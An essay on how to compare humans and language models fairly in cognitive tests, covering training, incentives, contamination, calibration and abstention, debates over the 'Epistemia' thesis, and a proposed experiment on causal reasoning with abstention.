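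Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine people's limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. His examples come mainly from image recognition, but the same problem arises with language models.

Adapting the task can create new differences. In the ConceptARC study, replacing coloured grids with numbers avoided the models' difficulty with images, but it also let Claude sort the colours by their numerical values, which would hardly occur to anyone looking at the grids. Neither format put people and models on equal terms. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner notes that psychologists can't give identical tests even to different animal species, because their senses, motives and bodies differ.

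### Practice, answer format and time to think

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys", not the nearer nouns. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples or other guidance. When Andrew Lampinen then put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

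The collider experiments have a similar mismatch. The students had learned the story beforehand and could see a diagram, whereas the models received the full story with every question. It is hard to say which group this favoured.

Giving people and models the same instructions and worked examples would make the comparison fairer, but nobody knows how many examples in a prompt equal ten minutes of training. Researchers could give some respondents in each group no examples, others two and others eight, then compare how much each group improves.

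The required answer format can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the explicit answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with a false-belief test, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away. A model without training as an assistant may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability.

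Probabilities can be read directly from a model but not from a person. A study that compares a model's probabilities with people's stated confidence therefore measures different things in the two groups. It is safer to report both the model's probabilities and its stated confidence, and to compare only its stated confidence directly with people's.

Time to think also affects how well a model does. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation before it answers, with researchers choosing the number of repetitions. In one problem, someone putting glow sticks into jars has to get larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to fill in what that is. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". A wrong answer from a model that has to reply at once is therefore weak evidence that it can't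 solve the problem, just as a student who gets a sum wrong in their head might still get it right on paper.

Competing processes inside a network can also hide an ability. Small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic can develop a general method and still make mistakes, because memorized answers interfere with it until further training removes them. If similar interference happens in language models, a model might understand that rain dries the soil on an imaginary planet and still answer "wet".

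A defender could excuse any failure in this way. Millière and Rathkopf accept an excuse only if the obstacle lowers performance and is independent of the capacity under test. Counting 100 patients meets the second condition in a test of causal judgment, because a respondent can know to compare the two recovery rates and still miscount. Failing to notice that a question lacks information doesn't meet it in a test of abstention, because noticing is part of the capacity being tested. Researchers then have to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether performance improves, as they did with Nim.

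### Unequal incentives

Koriat and Goldsmith paid students for right answers, while Kumaran's team told GPT-4o that it was better to be safe than sorry. If one group withholds more answers than the other, the difference in incentives may explain it. Similarly, an animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may recognize itself but not care about the mark.

Researchers can't pay a model for its answers, but they can test some people without paying them. If people who play for points behave like people who play for money, the lack of payment is unlikely to explain the differences between people and models. FeldmanHall's small second study suggests that real money may matter less than expected, but it concerned electric shocks rather than test answers.

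### Questions the model has met before

A model's training text may contain a published test and its answers. Melanie Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that this seems to happen rather often. She also describes "approximate retrieval", Subbarao Kambhampati's term for working out an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact question.

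Samiei's team renamed the blickets, which helps with the first problem but not the second, because a model could still recognize the kind of puzzle. A better remedy is to write new questions in which a small change reverses the familiar answer. A respondent that relies on the closest known problem will then get one of the two versions wrong. People may know published tests too, so researchers should ask them afterwards whether they recognized the test.

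### One model is not a crowd

GPT-5's 24 runs per rule in the study by Samiei's team, four on each of six arrangements, provide less information than 24 separate cases would, because runs on the same arrangement tend to resemble one another. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of runs, k is the number of runs per arrangement and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With n = 24 and k = 4, this gives 24 cases if ρ is 0, about 10 if ρ is 0.5 and only 6 if ρ is 1.

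Testing more arrangements would make the estimate for GPT-5 more precise, but the estimate would still apply only to GPT-5. Results from 100 runs of one model don't generalize to other models the way results from a sample of 100 people generalize to other people. Researchers should count each model as one respondent and test models from several developers.

Averaging human results causes a related problem. The 48 students in the collider experiment showed an average explaining-away difference of about 0.1. They may all have explained away a little, or 14 of them may have shown a difference of 0.35, as in the worked example of the smoke alarm, while the other 34 showed none (14 × 0.35 / 48 ≈ 0.1). A model with a difference of 0.35 would be unlike the average student in either case, but in the second case it would reason like 14 of the students.

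Firestone notes that the same dress can look black and blue to one person and white and gold to another, though their brains are built alike. Studies should therefore report the spread of people's results and the share of people who differ from the human average by as much as the model does.

### Judging models by an ideal person

Researchers can interpret the results of a fair test unfairly. Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an exaggerated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), by Raphaël Millière, applies the idea to grammar, where someone might demand near-perfect scores from a network before crediting it with human-like ability, but treat people's mistakes as slips.

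Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be general. They argue that the test should be whether the method works on new cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers in an unusual way, but it would still be competent at addition if its method worked for numbers it hadn't memorized. By the same standard, Claude Sonnet 4's rule for the row of colours is worse, because it depends on arbitrary numbers.

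*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. People may decide when to abstain by noticing that an answer was hard to recall, but a respondent without this experience might still be able to judge its chances of being right in some other way.

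### A person with institutions and a model without

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning that fluent text can take the place of judgment, but object to the seven-stage comparison behind it. In their view, Quattrociocchi and colleagues credit a person with a body, a past, social ties and institutions, while reducing the model to its internal calculations. The comparison leaves out the model's training, search tools, interface and users, so its premises produce much of the reported difference.

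They also doubt that the stages correspond to each other. Calling the cutting of text into tokens a poor version of perception is like calling the movement of a pen a poor version of interpreting the legal argument written with it. And they find the picture of people too flattering, since people often reason from correlations, misjudge their own certainty and fail to suspend judgment. Much of people's reliability comes from written records, replication and review by others.

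Cabitza and Colombo would therefore evaluate the whole practice in which someone uses a model. That includes the prompt, the generated text, how people interpret and check it, what they do with it and who answers for the consequences. They contrast a clinician who consults a general-purpose model alone with one whose system does the following:

- It retrieves passages from an accredited guideline and shows them separately from the model's own summary.
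- It displays conflicts between sources.
- It requires the clinician to verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record.

The model could be the same in both cases. An evaluation would measure how well the clinician and the system together find sources, catch errors, abstain and revise first impressions. It would also test whether the clinician keeps the skills needed to check the system.

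The proposal is sensible for a hospital choosing software, but Cabitza and Colombo offer no experiment to show that the second arrangement works better. A busy clinician might countersign everything without reading it. Evaluating the whole practice also can't show whether the model itself registers uncertainty, since good results could come entirely from the clinician's checks. Cabitza and Colombo also concede more than they need to when they accept that models lack causal understanding and metacognitive awareness, because experiments on colliders and abstention have cast doubt on the strongest forms of both claims.

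Their objection is also weaker against those experiments than against the seven-stage framework. The students who answered questions about colliders had no colleagues or reference books, so the experiments compared an isolated person with an isolated model.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues already call human judgment slow, imperfect and biased, and argue that the world, other people and institutions keep correcting it. They could reasonably reply that this correction is the difference they mean to describe, so including it doesn't give people an unfair advantage. A doctor who misjudges a dose may see the patient get worse and remember it next time, whereas a model's mistake leaves the network unchanged unless a developer trains it further. They also regard search, tools and external memory as only partial remedies, which can make answers more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible.

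This answer defends their general contrast, but not their claim that nothing inside a model tracks uncertainty or likely error. That claim is about the model alone, so facts about human institutions can't support it. The three authors don't appear to have published a reply to Cabitza and Colombo. In *Epistemia and the limits of LLMs*, slides for a 2026 conference, Quattrociocchi restates the thesis that people come to mistake fluency for reliability.

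### Are the differences only a matter of calibration?

A separate reply to the framework starts from the premise that evidence never guarantees a conclusion, so both people and models need a way to decide whether to answer, check or hold back when the evidence is uncertain. Experience corrects people's confidence, while statistical patterns correct a model's. According to this reply, the supposed impossibilities are differences in how well confidence is calibrated.

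The reply is right to reject the word "impossible", since models do abstain below a confidence threshold when instructed to. But someone else wrote the instruction, so this behaviour alone can't show that the model monitors itself. The reply also assumes that a model's confidence is about whether its answer is correct, and recent results show that it often isn't.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) asked 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. Individual models complied in 6.9% to 79.6% of their abstentions. When Claude-5-Sonnet didn't comply, it mostly gave values such as 0.95 to 0.98, plausibly reporting its confidence in the decision to abstain. Counting these values as confidence in an answer would wrongly suggest that the model was badly overconfident, so the study measured calibration only on actual answers.

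*PROOF* (2026) included questions whose only correct option was "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose that option on 97.84% of them, but it usually chose it on ordinary questions too, and got only 6.58% of those right. Ministral-3-14B was far more accurate on facts and came closest to being calibrated, yet it picked a false option on 95.73% of the questions where "I don't know" was correct. Good calibration on ordinary questions therefore doesn't ensure that a model will abstain when it should.

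Quattrociocchi and colleagues could also point to *The Polite Liar* (2025), which argues that calibration isn't humility. Suppose a model is 60% sure of the date the steam engine was invented, but states it without any sign of doubt. The model may be perfectly calibrated, but the user still can't tell how much to trust the date. This is a serious problem, but developers could reduce it by displaying the model's confidence. Because the problem concerns what the user learns, it leaves open whether the model has a useful signal of its own uncertainty.

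### How old is the evidence?

The main comparisons cover quite different generations of models:

| Study | Models, or some of them | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and colleagues, football predictions | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard | Same task |
| Cheung and colleagues, moral dilemmas | GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 | Same dilemmas |
| Keeling and colleagues, points and pain | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | None |
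| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B | None |
| Dettki and colleagues, colliders | Over 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Students from a 2017 study |
| Samiei and colleagues, hidden rules | GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same task |
| Kamath and colleagues, likelihood ratings | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same task |
| Okumura, business advice | GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |

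None of the models that people were compared with here is newer than late 2025. Okumura tested newer ones, but without people.

Even an old model's success disproves a claim that no language model can do a task, but an old model's failure may not carry over to later models. For example, the way models handled explaining away changed after GPT-3.5.

But newer models aren't better in every respect. Tülu 3 abstained less appropriately after its last stage of training. A new round of training can also reverse a habit without anyone intending it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no" in moral dilemmas, while Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes", so a result for one version may not hold even for the next.

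Access to tools also changes what a test measures. A model that can search the web may find a fact when it would otherwise have had to abstain. It then needs to evaluate its sources, and the agents in the study by Sun's team often detected conflicts that they didn't report. A model whose unaided answers follow simple associations could also run a program to calculate the correct probabilities for a collider, provided it set up the calculation correctly. A fair comparison would give people the same search engine and software, and test both groups with and without them.

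### A fair experiment

One experiment could test abstention and causal reasoning together. Respondents see records for 20 invented remedies, each with 1,000 people who took it and 1,000 who didn't. For each remedy, they can abstain or say whether it helps people recover. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, so respondents should answer only when they are more than 75% sure.

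Each set of records has two versions with identical numbers. In one, chance decided who got the remedy, for example because a delivery reached only even-numbered houses, so the records are enough to tell whether the remedy works. In the other, patients decided for themselves, so how sick they were could create a difference in recovery rates or hide one. The researchers make half the remedies effective, regardless of what the records in the second version seem to show, and tell everyone this proportion.

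Each respondent sees ten remedies of each kind and only one version of each set of records. These are the expected scores:

| Strategy | Chance decided | Patients decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the recovery rates | 10 | 5 − 15 = −10 | 0 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only if chance decided | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The design follows several practices recommended in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, such as matched trials, materials tested in a pilot study, a large group of people and controls for memorization:

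- **Instructions.** Everyone reads the same text and solves the same four practice problems with feedback. A separate group of people tries the materials first.
- **Incentives.** Half the people play only for points, as the models do. The other half start with €12, gain 20 cents for each right answer and lose 60 cents for each error, so the starting sum covers even 20 errors.
- **Thinking.** Half the people in each payment group have 30 seconds per problem, and the rest have paper and no time limit. Each model answers once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning.
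- **New material.** A program generates the remedies and numbers after the models' release. The descriptions of how people got the remedy vary, so that no single word such as "random" gives away the answer. The order of the options varies too.
- **Respondents.** The laboratory tests 400 people and at least eight current models from four or more developers, with 50 runs per model and condition. It counts each model as one respondent and reports where it falls among the individual people.
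- **Second pass.** Respondents then answer the problems they declined. This shows whether they withheld answers they could have got right.

To test Cabitza and Colombo's proposal, the laboratory could have another 200 people solve the problems with a model's advice. Half would see only the model's answer. The others would also see the sentence about how patients got the remedy, and would have to check that it supports the answer. If the second group caught more of the model's errors, the procedure for using the model would have improved the judgment.

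Quattrociocchi and colleagues' account implies that models will treat both versions of the records alike, while people will hold back mainly when patients decided for themselves. A model that scored close to 10, whatever the wording, would count against the first prediction. If most people scored close to 0, the second prediction would be wrong, even if every model failed too.
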